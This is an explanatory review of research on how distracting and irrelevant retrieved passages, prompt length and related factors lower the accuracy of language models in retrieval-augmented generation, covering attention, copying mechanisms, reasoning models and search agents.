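Even random passages contain names and dates that could distract a model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to test the effect of length with as little distraction as possible. They split problems into the evidence and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In separate tests, the filler was essays, blank spaces, or tokens hidden from the model's attention.

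The researchers also tested whether the model could still find the evidence by asking it to copy the text exactly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B copied it correctly 97% of the time, both with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays as filler. But its accuracy on the questions fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with the essays. Using blank spaces as filler lowered accuracy by 20 points, and using hidden tokens lowered it by 21. Accuracy still fell by 19 points when the blank spaces came before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question.

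One of their examples gives the model three facts: x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 equals x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly worked out that x2 is 100. Three steps later, it concluded that it couldn't find x3 because x2 was unknown.

Most losses were smaller for commercial models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Gemini 2.0 lost 4 points on MMLU and gained 6 on GSM8K. Claude apparently lost 68 points on MMLU, but its published results are identical for two unrelated tasks, so they may contain an error.

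These results don't translate directly to a typical RAG prompt. Ten passages of 100 words are perhaps 1,500 tokens, while the shortest filler Du and colleagues tested was 3,750 tokens. At that length, blank spaces lowered Llama's accuracy by 11.5 points on MMLU but only 0.4 on GSM8K. The tasks also mostly require reasoning, whereas to answer a question about Lincoln's birthday the model only has to find a date.

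### Topic and length together

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) compared filler, random passages and distractors at the same total length. They put one gold passage in each prompt and filled the rest with repetitions of a few simple sentences ("The grass is green"), random Wikipedia passages, or passages that BM25 ranked highly for the question. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove any BM25 passages that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, with 200 questions per test.

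| Rest of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 4,000 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentences | 89.0% | 87.0% | 84.5% | 68.0% |
| Random passages | 88.5% | 82.5% | 78.5% | 44.5% |
| Distractors | 85.0% | 62.5% | 73.5% | 32.0% |

When prompts grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama's score fell by 2 points with repeated sentences, 6 with random passages and 22.5 with distractors. The gap between random passages and distractors grew from 3.5 to 20 points, so being on topic did more harm in longer prompts, and the effects of topic and length can't simply be added together. Qwen's score fell by 34 points as the number of random passages grew, and it was another 12.5 points lower with distractors at the full length. Topic therefore caused most of Llama's loss in long prompts, while most of Qwen's would have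 happened with any varied text.

Gao and colleagues then mixed random passages and distractors in different proportions. At 128,000 tokens, replacing 10% of the random passages with distractors lowered Llama's accuracy from 82.5% to 66.0%. Replacing all of them lowered it only a little further, to 62.5%. The "drop" in the paper's title refers to the small share of distractors that causes most of the decline, but 10% of a prompt this size is about 100 passages. With 1%, or about ten distractors, accuracy was 76.5%.

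Filtering also shortens a prompt, so an improvement after filtering doesn't prove that the removed passages were misleading. To separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors, Gao and colleagues started with prompts of 131,000 tokens and removed only distractors from some and only random passages from others. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both cases until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens. They conclude that partial filtering helps mainly by shortening the prompt.

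However, distractors still made up 44% of the added text in the filtered 47,000-token prompts, or well over 100 passages. Once their share had fallen to 3%, at 27,000 tokens, removing distractors worked clearly better than removing random passages. Gao and colleagues consider such a low share hard to reach in practice. It may be easier in a prompt with ten passages, where a filter might have to remove only two or three.

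In the fixed-length experiment by Repantis and colleagues, Phi-2's exact-match score was 52.5% with only the gold passage and 24.5% with 19 hard distractors. Replacing 15 of these with passages from much further down the ranking recovered only 6 of the 28 lost points. Given the steep early loss, the four hard distractors still in the prompt could have caused much of the remaining 22-point loss, so it shouldn't be attributed to length. The recovery also depended on passage length. With 80 words per passage instead of 50, Qwen2.5-1.5B's exact-match score didn't recover at all.

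### Whole documents and newer models

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) applied the random-passage control to whole documents and more recent commercial models. It used 270 questions about 85 documents, including research papers, product manuals and financial reports. Each prompt contained the source document alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on a similar topic but without the answer, or random documents that served as distractors for other questions. Both kinds therefore came from the same pool and were 10 to 40 pages long.

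| Model | Source document only | Two distractors | Two random documents | Four distractors | Four random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Two distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random documents did, and four distractors lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random documents did. The combined difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The other two models showed no consistent difference.

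The prompts with distractors were somewhat longer despite the matching, but this probably explains little of the gap. With two added documents, the median prompt was about 28,000 characters longer with distractors than with random documents. Going from two random documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, the extra length would account for about half a point.

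A bigger concern is that Luo and colleagues base their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions. Selecting a model that way makes a significant result more likely. Averaged over all three models, the gap was only 1.1 points with two documents and 1.7 with four. The distractors may also have been fairly mild. The researchers chose them mainly for similarity to the source document, so many may not have contained a plausible competing answer.

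## Theory and evidence from inside the model

Distractors usually lower accuracy more than random passages of the same length do, so some of the harm must come from their content. There are four main explanations for how this happens. More than one could be right, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Idea | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for attention | A distractor draws the model's attention away from the gold passage | Harm grows with the number of distractors and their similarity to the question |
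| Copying from the prompt | Words in the prompt become more likely in the answer | Wrong answers come from the passages |
| Assumed helpfulness | Training has taught the model that passages contain the answer | The model answers from a distractor when it should abstain, and different training reduces this |
| Conflict with memory | A passage overrides what the model learned in training | Harm falls on questions the model can answer without passages |

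### Competition for attention

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer has several attention heads. At each token, a head computes a score *s* for every token so far. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the head passes on a weighted average of the information from the tokens. The weight of item *i* is

w_i = e^(s_i) / Σⱼ e^(s_j)

The weights add up to 1, so one passage can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose, for example, that each passage is a single item and that the gold passage scores 5, a distractor 4 and a random passage 0.

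| Passages added to the gold passage | Weight of the gold passage |
|---|---|
| One random passage | 99% |
| One distractor | 73% |
| Ten random passages | 94% |
| Ten distractors | 21% |

Because of the exponential, a distractor gets about 55 times the weight of a random passage. With ten distractors, the gold passage still has more weight than any other single passage, but the distractors together have 79% of the total. If all ten gave Robert Todd Lincoln's birth date, that date would have most of the weight.

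The same arithmetic fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a small share of distractors causes most of the harm in a very long prompt. With 1,000 added passages, the gold passage's weight is 13% if all of them are random, 2% if 100 are distractors, and 0.3% if all 1,000 are distractors. This is only suggestive, because the scores are invented and accuracy isn't proportional to attention. A real model also has many attention heads, and some may single out the gold passage while others don't.

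Two studies measured attention in real models. Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and it wrongly answered "Han Solo". Their heat map shows how much attention went from the answer's tokens to each passage at each layer. A distractor titled "Han Solo" received much more than the gold passage, and the researchers suggest that this contributed to the error. But Llama-2 made the same mistake without any distractors. The attention could even be a result of the answer, since a model that has just written "Han" might well attend to a passage about Han Solo.

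*Lost in the Noise* compared correct and incorrect answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on many simple arithmetic problems with a misleading sentence added. In a problem about a cat and a dog, for example, the added sentence gave a 46% probability that they had certain weights. The model attended much more strongly to the added sentence when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The problems didn't involve retrieved passages.

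Attention weights are weak evidence that attending to a distractor causes errors. A high weight shows that a head took information from a passage, but later layers may discard that information or use it to rule the passage out. *Lost in the Noise* acknowledges that a model may attend to a distractor in order to disregard it. Harder problems could also increase both errors and attention to the distractor. To show that a mechanism causes errors, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether the answers change.

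### Copying from the prompt

A word becomes more likely in a model's output simply because it appeared in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They gave models an unfinished statement, such as "Greece is located on the continent of", and put one of four kinds of text before it:

- a similar fact about something else, such as "Japan is in Asia"
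- an unrelated fact, such as "Bananas are yellow"
- a single random word, such as "Promotion"
- a false version of the similar fact, such as "Japan is in Africa"

In all five models tested, the word from the added text ("Asia", "yellow", "Promotion" or "Africa") became more likely as the next word. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The probability of a distracting word often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it typically started between 0.001% and 0.1%. Even a hundredfold rise would therefore leave it at 10% or less, too low to displace an answer that already has a high probability. A plausible wrong date for Lincoln's birth might start with a higher probability.

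The added text sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but when a sentence about the language of Russia came before the prompt, its top completions were about Spanish.

Entrainment doesn't require a repeated phrase, whereas "induction heads", an older finding, copy whatever followed the same phrase earlier in the prompt. If a model starts its answer with "Lincoln was born on", and a passage about Robert contains "Lincoln was born on August 1, 1843", induction heads would make "August" more likely. Entrainment could also raise the probability of this wrong date.

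Niu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. They attached a switch to each head and trained the switches to raise the correct word's score relative to the distracting one, while turning off as few heads as possible. This selected 36 heads for questions about capital cities and between 30 and 110 for other kinds of fact, with only some overlap.

With no added text, the distracting capital ranked about 1,757th among the model's candidates for the next token. Adding a sentence that contained it raised it to about 38th. Switching off the 36 heads dropped it back to about 1,290th, so these heads cause much of the entrainment. Switching them off also lowered the model's performance at arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by no more than about 3%. But the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 with or without the added sentence, so the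 copying caused hardly any errors in this test.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether such copying lowers accuracy when a model writes a full answer. The models answered questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" after a true sentence about another case, such as "Paris is part of France." Like the sentence about Robert, this gives the right kind of answer for the wrong subject. Liu and Chu found that a shared set of heads, 2% to 4% of the total, contributed to copying across many kinds of fact. The table shows accuracy for two instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests.

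| Model | No added sentence | Added sentence | Added sentence, shared heads off | Added sentence, random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.8% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 75.5% |

Switching off the shared heads restored more than half of Gemma's lost accuracy and almost all of Llama's, while switching off the same number of random heads restored none. This is good evidence that copying caused many of these errors. A third instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B, lost no accuracy from the added sentence.

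Removing more of the copying didn't improve accuracy further. When Liu and Chu turned off heads chosen separately for each kind of fact, they eliminated nearly all the entrainment, but accuracy averaged over six models was lower than with the shared heads off (62.1% against 64.5%). Without any added sentence, these larger cuts lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, so the heads evidently also help the model answer correctly. The prompts were much simpler than those in a RAG system, with one short sentence and no gold passage.

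This kind of copying gets weaker as models grow. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured changes in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token, in two older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. When a question about Germany's capital followed a related sentence, such as one saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the sentence raised the logits of both the wrong answer and the correct one.

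| Model size | Rise for the wrong answer | Rise for the correct answer | Change in the odds of wrong against correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million parameters | 7.06 | 1.35 | About 300 times higher |
| 13 billion parameters | 3.90 | 3.34 | About 1.7 times higher |

The last column is *e* raised to the difference between the two rises. In the larger model, the related sentence still favoured the wrong answer, but only slightly. Random words showed the opposite trend, with their logits rising by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at filtering out text that conflicts with what they learned in training, and that a meaningless word isn't filtered out because it doesn't conflict with anything. They didn't test this explanation by intervening in the models.

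Liu and Chu also found that larger models, including newer ones, copied true sentences modestly less. Having a sentence in the prompt raised its log-probability by an average of 3.91 per token in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. Copying of false statements fell about fourfold with model size in Kukreja and colleagues' tests but rose slightly in Liu and Chu's, which scored whole sentences instead of single tokens.

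### Assumed helpfulness

If a model learns to answer questions mostly from passages that contain the answer, it may learn to expect an answer in any passage that seems to fit the question. Wu and colleagues found that a passage about Bonaparte living in Baltimore misled models about Erving's birthplace less often than one linking Erving to that city. If models treated every passage as evidence, the two passages would have misled them equally often.

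Liu and Chu found that added sentences reduced accuracy less after instruction tuning. The average loss shrank from 25.5 to 15.3 points for Gemma, from 31.9 to 9.5 for Llama and from 13.5 to 4.5 for Mistral. If instruction tuning taught models to trust whatever is in the prompt, the loss should have grown. But the comparison doesn't isolate the model's expectations about passages. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and that alone could account for the improvement.

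Fine-tuning a generator on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages, as the RetRobust method does, is a closer test. In *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared RetRobust with ordinary RAG using Llama-2-7B. When all the retrieved passages were hard negatives, RetRobust raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.2% on TriviaQA and from 23.9% to 30.0% on WebQuestions. When none of the passages were hard negatives, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 and 1.2 points.

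The explanation predicts this pattern, since a habit of expecting an answer should do the most harm when the passages don't contain one. But fine-tuning may also have improved the model's ability to tell passages apart or recall facts. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with passages that always contain the answer and the other with passages that often lack it.

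### Conflict with memory

Xu and colleagues also developed a formal theory of when retrieved text helps a model and when it conflicts with the model's own knowledge. They treat the next token as a mixture of two predictions, one based on the retrieved text and one on what the model learned in training. The theory assumes that an unseen "concept" generates each piece of text, that the model infers this concept from the prompt, and that the retrieved passages share a single concept, *z*\*. From this they derive the difference

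benefit − detriment = KL(p_R(*r*) ‖ p(*r* | *z*)) − KL(p_R(*r*) ‖ p(*r* | *z*\*))

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 if they are identical. p_R is the distribution of words in the retrieved text, and p is the model's. The first term measures how much the text differs from what the model would predict from its own concepts, *z*. Xu and colleagues treat this as the benefit, because they interpret the difference as new information. The second term measures how much the text still differs from the model's predictions when the model uses the text's own concept. They treat this as the potential harm, because they interpret the difference as resistance from knowledge that contradicts the text.

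A system can't easily compute these terms, but the paper's main result gives an approximate way to compare them. Let *D* be the distance between the model's prediction with the passages and the prediction of the retrieved text, and let *M* be the distance between the model's predictions with and without the passages. The benefit outweighs the harm if *D* < *M*.

This rule has a problem with distractors. Suppose that without passages, a model gives "February" a 60% probability and "August" 40% as the first word of Lincoln's birth date. The only retrieved passage is about Robert, so it gives "August" 100%. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities.

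| Strength of the distractor | "August" with the passage | *D* | *M* | Word the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 0.9 | 0.3 | "February" |
| Strong | 90% | 0.2 | 1.0 | "August" |

The rule rejects the passage when it changes the prediction only slightly, but accepts it when it changes the prediction a lot. Xu and colleagues interpret a large difference from the model's knowledge as a benefit because a perfect text would match the truth. The theory has no term for a passage that is true but about someone else, like the one about Robert, so it models contradiction better than distraction.

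The rule can still improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues built Tok-RAG, which generates an answer with and without passages in parallel and applies an approximation of the rule whenever the two next tokens differ. When every passage was a hard negative, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 43.8% to 53.5%. The gain on SQuAD was smaller, from 8.6% to 12.8%, perhaps because the model had learned fewer of the answers in training. Tok-RAG also gained 3.8 points on TriviaQA with no hard negatives, so not all of its improvement comes from resisting distractors.

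The researchers tested the rule directly on Natural Questions by using it to predict whether passages would correct the next token or make it wrong. Its AUC (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) was 70.5 for Llama-2 but only about 58 for OPT and Mistral.

Conflict with memory can't explain most of the harm in the experiments with a gold passage. Llama-2 answered 11.2% of Natural Questions correctly from memory, but adding 18 distractors lowered its accuracy with the gold passage by 38 percentage points. Most of the lost answers must therefore have been ones the model could get only from the gold passage, although length and position caused some of the drop.

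### Retrieved passages as noisy examples

A different theory compares retrieved passages to the worked examples used in in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, studied a simple version in which one layer of attention without softmax predicts a number *y* from a list of numbers *x*. The prompt has *m* ordinary examples and *n* retrieved ones. Each retrieved example has an *x* close to the one in the question, but its *y* contains random error, or noise.

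If all retrieved examples are equally noisy, adding more of them averages out the noise, and this part of the error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. But it also increases a systematic error, because the retrieved examples cluster around the question while the model was trained on examples spread more widely. For a list of *d* numbers, the bound on the systematic error is proportional to

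*d*/*m* + *d*² (*n*/(*m* + *n*))²

The squared fraction is 0.25 when half the examples are retrieved and 0.81 when nine-tenths are. The best number of retrieved examples is therefore limited, and extra ones eventually do harm. In another version, examples further from the question are noisier, and if the noise grows fast enough with rank, adding low-ranked examples makes the total error grow without limit.

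These results may explain why accuracy falls at large *k*, but they don't explain distractors. The second version assumes that text closer to the question is more likely to have the right answer, but a distractor is close to the question and doesn't have it. The linear function is also a problem, because it always gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A passage about Robert is close to a question about his father, but their birth dates are 34 years apart. In this model, the answer in an accurate example close to the question could never be so far from the right one.

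Guo and colleagues also tested two retrieval-based models, ATLAS and RAVEN, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When they added more retrieved question-and-answer examples from the training set, accuracy rose and then fell, as the theory suggests. With Wikipedia passages, which are closer to ordinary RAG, accuracy rose slowly but steadily with up to 40 passages, without reaching the harmful stage.

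### Strengthening neurons that use the passages

Researchers can also intervene on individual neurons, the small units that process information between attention steps. In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) looked for neurons that help a model use the right passage. They gave the model 100 questions, each with two gold passages and eight distractors, and estimated how much each neuron's response to the passages raised the probability of the correct answer. They kept neurons whose contribution was both large and variable across questions, reasoning that a neuron that responds equally to every passage isn't selective.

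Multiplying the weights of five selected neurons, out of 458,752 in Llama-3-8B, by seven raised average accuracy on seven datasets from 55.1% to 58.9%. Strengthening randomly chosen neurons had no such effect. The gain for Qwen-2.5-7B was only about 1 point.

The next table splits Llama's results by whether any retrieved document contained the answer.

| Dataset | Answer retrieved, before | Answer retrieved, after | Answer not retrieved, before | Answer not retrieved, after |
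|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.0% | 82.0% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| SciQ | 73.6% | 78.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 72.8% | 79.5% | 15.2% | 19.6% |

The five neurons seem to help the model use passages selectively. When no document contained the answer, the edit lowered accuracy only slightly on SciQ and raised it on the other two datasets. If the edit had simply made the model rely more on any passage, accuracy should have fallen.

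This doesn't show how distractors cause errors, because Kim and Park strengthened neurons that favour the correct answer and didn't remove neurons that favour a wrong answer. The selection method is also somewhat fragile. Its measure of variation depends on the order in which the 100 questions are processed. With measures that don't depend on order, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.4% to between 63.5% and 64.6%, compared with 62.8% for ordinary RAG.

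### Why a plausible wrong answer does harm

Attention and copying together best explain why a plausible wrong answer causes errors. The model gives a high attention weight to a passage that closely matches the question, and copying then makes the model more likely to output the candidate answer in that passage.

Competition for attention alone would make the model worse at using the gold passage, but it doesn't explain why a candidate answer in the distracting passage matters so much. Copying explains this and fits Jia and Liang's finding that nearly all new wrong answers came from the added sentence. But if the model copied regardless of relevance, it would be about as likely to answer "Baltimore" from a passage about Bonaparte as from one about Erving. The difference comes from how well the passage matches the question. In Kukreja and colleagues' largest model, the logit of a wrong answer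 in a related sentence rose about twice as much as that of a random word.

Xu and colleagues' measurements inside Llama-2-7B are consistent with this order of events. Attention to the retrieved text peaked around layer 23 of 32 and then fell, and the passages changed the model's word predictions mostly in later layers.

The head-switching experiments are the strongest evidence for the copying step, but they used single sentences. The *One Piece* question would be a more realistic test, because Llama-3.2-3B gave the Funimation date even though the prompt also contained the gold passage. If copying caused that mistake, switching off the heads responsible should restore the correct answer.

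## Tests on reasoning models, search agents and specialist documents

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models answering factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Many systems now use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and let them run several searches. Many also work with specialist documents such as company filings, where the wrong passage can be nearly identical to the right one. Distractors still cause errors in these settings, but the effect varies widely, and the largest published figures are hard to interpret.

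### Reasoning models on NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* introduced NoisyBench in January 2026, which adds distracting text to 11 existing datasets: three for RAG, three for reasoning, three for alignment (including BBQ, a test of social bias) and two for tool use. Seven reasoning models from 2025 answered 2,766 questions in each of four conditions: no added text, random documents, a random chat history, and hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the hard negatives for most of the datasets, but the RAG datasets came with their own.

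The table shows scores for four of the models on the RAG datasets with no added text, with random documents and with hard negatives, in that order. Questions in MultihopRAG and MuSiQue require facts from several passages. Experts refined SealQA's questions until leading models kept failing them.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
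| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 / 50.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 60.0 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 64.0 / 22.2 |

Hard negatives lowered Gemini's score by 50 points on MuSiQue but by less than 2 on SealQA. They lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 23 points on SealQA, 21 on MuSiQue and 5 on MultihopRAG.

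The paper doesn't specify whether the gold passages stayed in the prompt when the hard negatives were added. If they didn't, much of the loss came from missing evidence rather than distraction. Two of its examples suggest that the answer was sometimes in the prompt. One is a SealQA question about who has won the most Grammys for album of the year. The text labelled as a hard negative describes fans celebrating Taylor Swift's fourth win, but also includes a sentence crediting the record to the sound engineer Serban Ghenea, with five. In the other example, a model's reasoning mentions a document about the elevation of Fort Davis, which is the correct answer.

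The scores don't show whether the gold passages were still there. If they were, a 50-point loss would be surprising for Gemini-2.5-Pro, since one hard distractor lowered the much weaker Llama-3.3-70B's score by about 6 points in Amiraz and colleagues' test. But gpt-oss-120b's scores of 72.4 and 64.3 would be surprisingly high without the gold passages.

These scores are also pass@*k* rather than ordinary accuracy, so a question counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. NoisyBench sets *k* to 8 when the original dataset didn't specify a number. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly would score about 94% with eight independent attempts. The paper also gives two different scores for what appears to be the same Qwen3-30B model with hard negatives on MuSiQue: 22.2 in the main comparison and 46.5 as the baseline for its training experiments.

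The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. The model with that drop was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. This average is a harmonic mean, which for *n* scores *x*ᵢ is

*n* / Σ(1/*x*ᵢ)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can largely determine the harmonic mean. With hard negatives, this model scored 0.8 on the retail part of TauBench, a simulation of customer service. That score makes up 72% of the sum of reciprocals. Without that dataset, hard negatives would lower the harmonic mean by about 51%, from 41.5 to 20.3. They lower the arithmetic mean of all 11 scores by 45%, from about 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the published drop is 38%, compared with 29% for the arithmetic mean.

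These are still large losses, but the paper is also wrong about the cause of one of them. In its own results, Gemini's BBQ score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard negatives, but only to 90.0 with random documents. The paper attributes the drop to 60.5 to random text, and concludes that random text alone can make a model misaligned.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning might help a model detect that a passage is about a different Lincoln from the one in the question, but it also gives the model more chances to generate a justification for using that passage.

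To test this, *Lost in the Noise* generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on some datasets, including MuSiQue, and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and dataset tested. Models also wrote more when the added text was more similar to the question, but not when it was simply longer.

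In the Fort Davis example, the question is which city is highest in the state where Dell ranks sixth among companies by revenue. The model quickly identified the state as Texas. It then went through documents about Tennessee, Lake Superior and a mountain in Nevada, considered Fort Davis and Fort Stockton, and answered Austin because Dell's headquarters are there.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the reason that longer answers contain more errors. But it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The model may instead keep writing because it hasn't reached a consistent answer. A better test would set the model's reasoning budget and vary it across runs.

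*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) compared small models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models had to find a figure in three pages of a company's filings and quote the text containing it. An answer counted as "confident-wrong" if it gave the wrong figure but backed it with a genuine quotation. Reasoning reduced these errors for all five ranked models that had the mode, and the reduction was significant for four. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors fell from 112 to 56 per 1,000 questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, from February 2026, they fell from 36 to 16, but overall accuracy also fell, from 82.7% to 74.6%, largely because the model often reached the output length limit before answering.

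The two results are compatible, because some reasoning can be better than none even if the longest reasoned answers tend to be wrong. Many of the errors in Nandula's test were mistakes about units, so part of the improvement is unrelated to distractors.

### Search agents

An agent that gets a page of distractors can search again, which a fixed pipeline can't do. When *Lost in the Noise* gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, the tools raised scores when no noise was added but lowered them in all three noisy conditions. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool output and carry early mistakes into later steps, but they didn't test these explanations separately. The noise was part of the task, so the agents couldn't remove it by searching again.

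*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a more realistic test, with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. People spent over 400 hours checking the evidence for the questions. If a question describes a person by five characteristics, for example, the evidence has to confirm all five. To find hard negatives, Chen, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler ones and ran a web search on each. The average question has 6 evidence documents and 76 hard negatives.

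GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when its prompt contained only the evidence documents. When it had to search for them, it answered 14.6% correctly with BM25 and 35.4% with a strong embedding retriever. Most of this gap probably comes from documents the agent never found. GPT-4.1 found 16.4% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 36.9% with the embedding retriever, close to its accuracy with each. GPT-5 found 79.0% with the embedding retriever and answered 70.1% of the questions correctly. The hard negatives may have contributed by outranking the evidence, but Chen and colleagues didn't run the agents on a collection without them.

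With the stronger retriever, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose from 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting to 34.6% at its highest. The number of searches per question also rose, from 2 to about 24, so the gain can't all come from better reasoning about what the model had found.

More searching doesn't reliably find the missing evidence, though. *Harness-Search* (2026) tested a system in which a separate component could reject a draft answer and send the agent back to search. In 1,667 of these rejections, at least one gold document was still missing. Further searching found a missing gold document in 347 of those cases, or about a fifth. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that when their first queries of a document collection failed, people quickly changed strategy, while agents often kept making minor changes to the wording. A slightly reworded query has a similar embedding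 to the original, so it will probably return many of the same distractors.

Even when a search finds the right document, the agent may not use it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, took questions from BrowseComp-Plus that a model had answered wrongly from memory and put the wrong answer into the conversation. They let two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, search for the correct answer. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of gold documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

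One reason is that the agents saw only a title and a short preview of each result unless they opened the page. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a gold page at the top of the first results, the agents often left it unopened. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. But in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and never gave an answer. These tests used only about 25 questions per model.

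In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that BM25 ranked highly but contained neither the correct answer nor the model's earlier wrong answer. Most of these passages would count as distractors. The table shows how often each model answered anyway.

| Model | Gave an answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 98.6% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.0% | 31.9% |
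| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41.8% | 57.8% |

The remaining responses contained no single answer or broke off. In three-quarters of these prompts, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, so the models might have answered less often with the passages alone. The large gap between models of similar size fits the earlier finding that some models rarely abstain, whatever passage they are given. It also means a newer model isn't necessarily safer when retrieval fails.

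An agent's own mistake can act like a distractor. When the prompt contained passages with the answer, Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower if the conversation also included its earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. An agent that reads a distractor, writes down a wrong conclusion and searches again can therefore still be misled by both after it finds the right page.

### Recent models on the live web

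The strongest evidence about models from 2026 comes from *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models with web search on questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 70.1% correct, followed by Gemini-3.1-Pro with 64.6%.

To find out why these two models failed, Hu and colleagues reran the questions they had got wrong. The procedure has three steps:

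1. Check whether the search results contained all the information needed for the answer.
2. Run the model again with only the gold documents. If it still fails, the cause is "interpretation", meaning that it can't work out the answer even from clean evidence.
3. If it succeeds, run it again with the gold documents and everything it had originally retrieved. If it now fails, the cause is "distraction".

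The first step is separate from the other two, so a single failure can involve both missing evidence and distraction. Distraction was the main cause of failure for these two models. The method's labels agreed closely with human checks (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

This is better evidence than guessing from a failed answer what went wrong, because it changes the prompt and observes the effect. But the third step also makes the prompt longer, and without a comparison using unrelated pages, the added length could explain some of the apparent distraction. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some reruns may have failed by chance. The sample is also small. The published percentages imply 144 questions, of which GPT-5.4 failed 43 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 51, and a few of those failures turned out to be due to errors in the reference answers.

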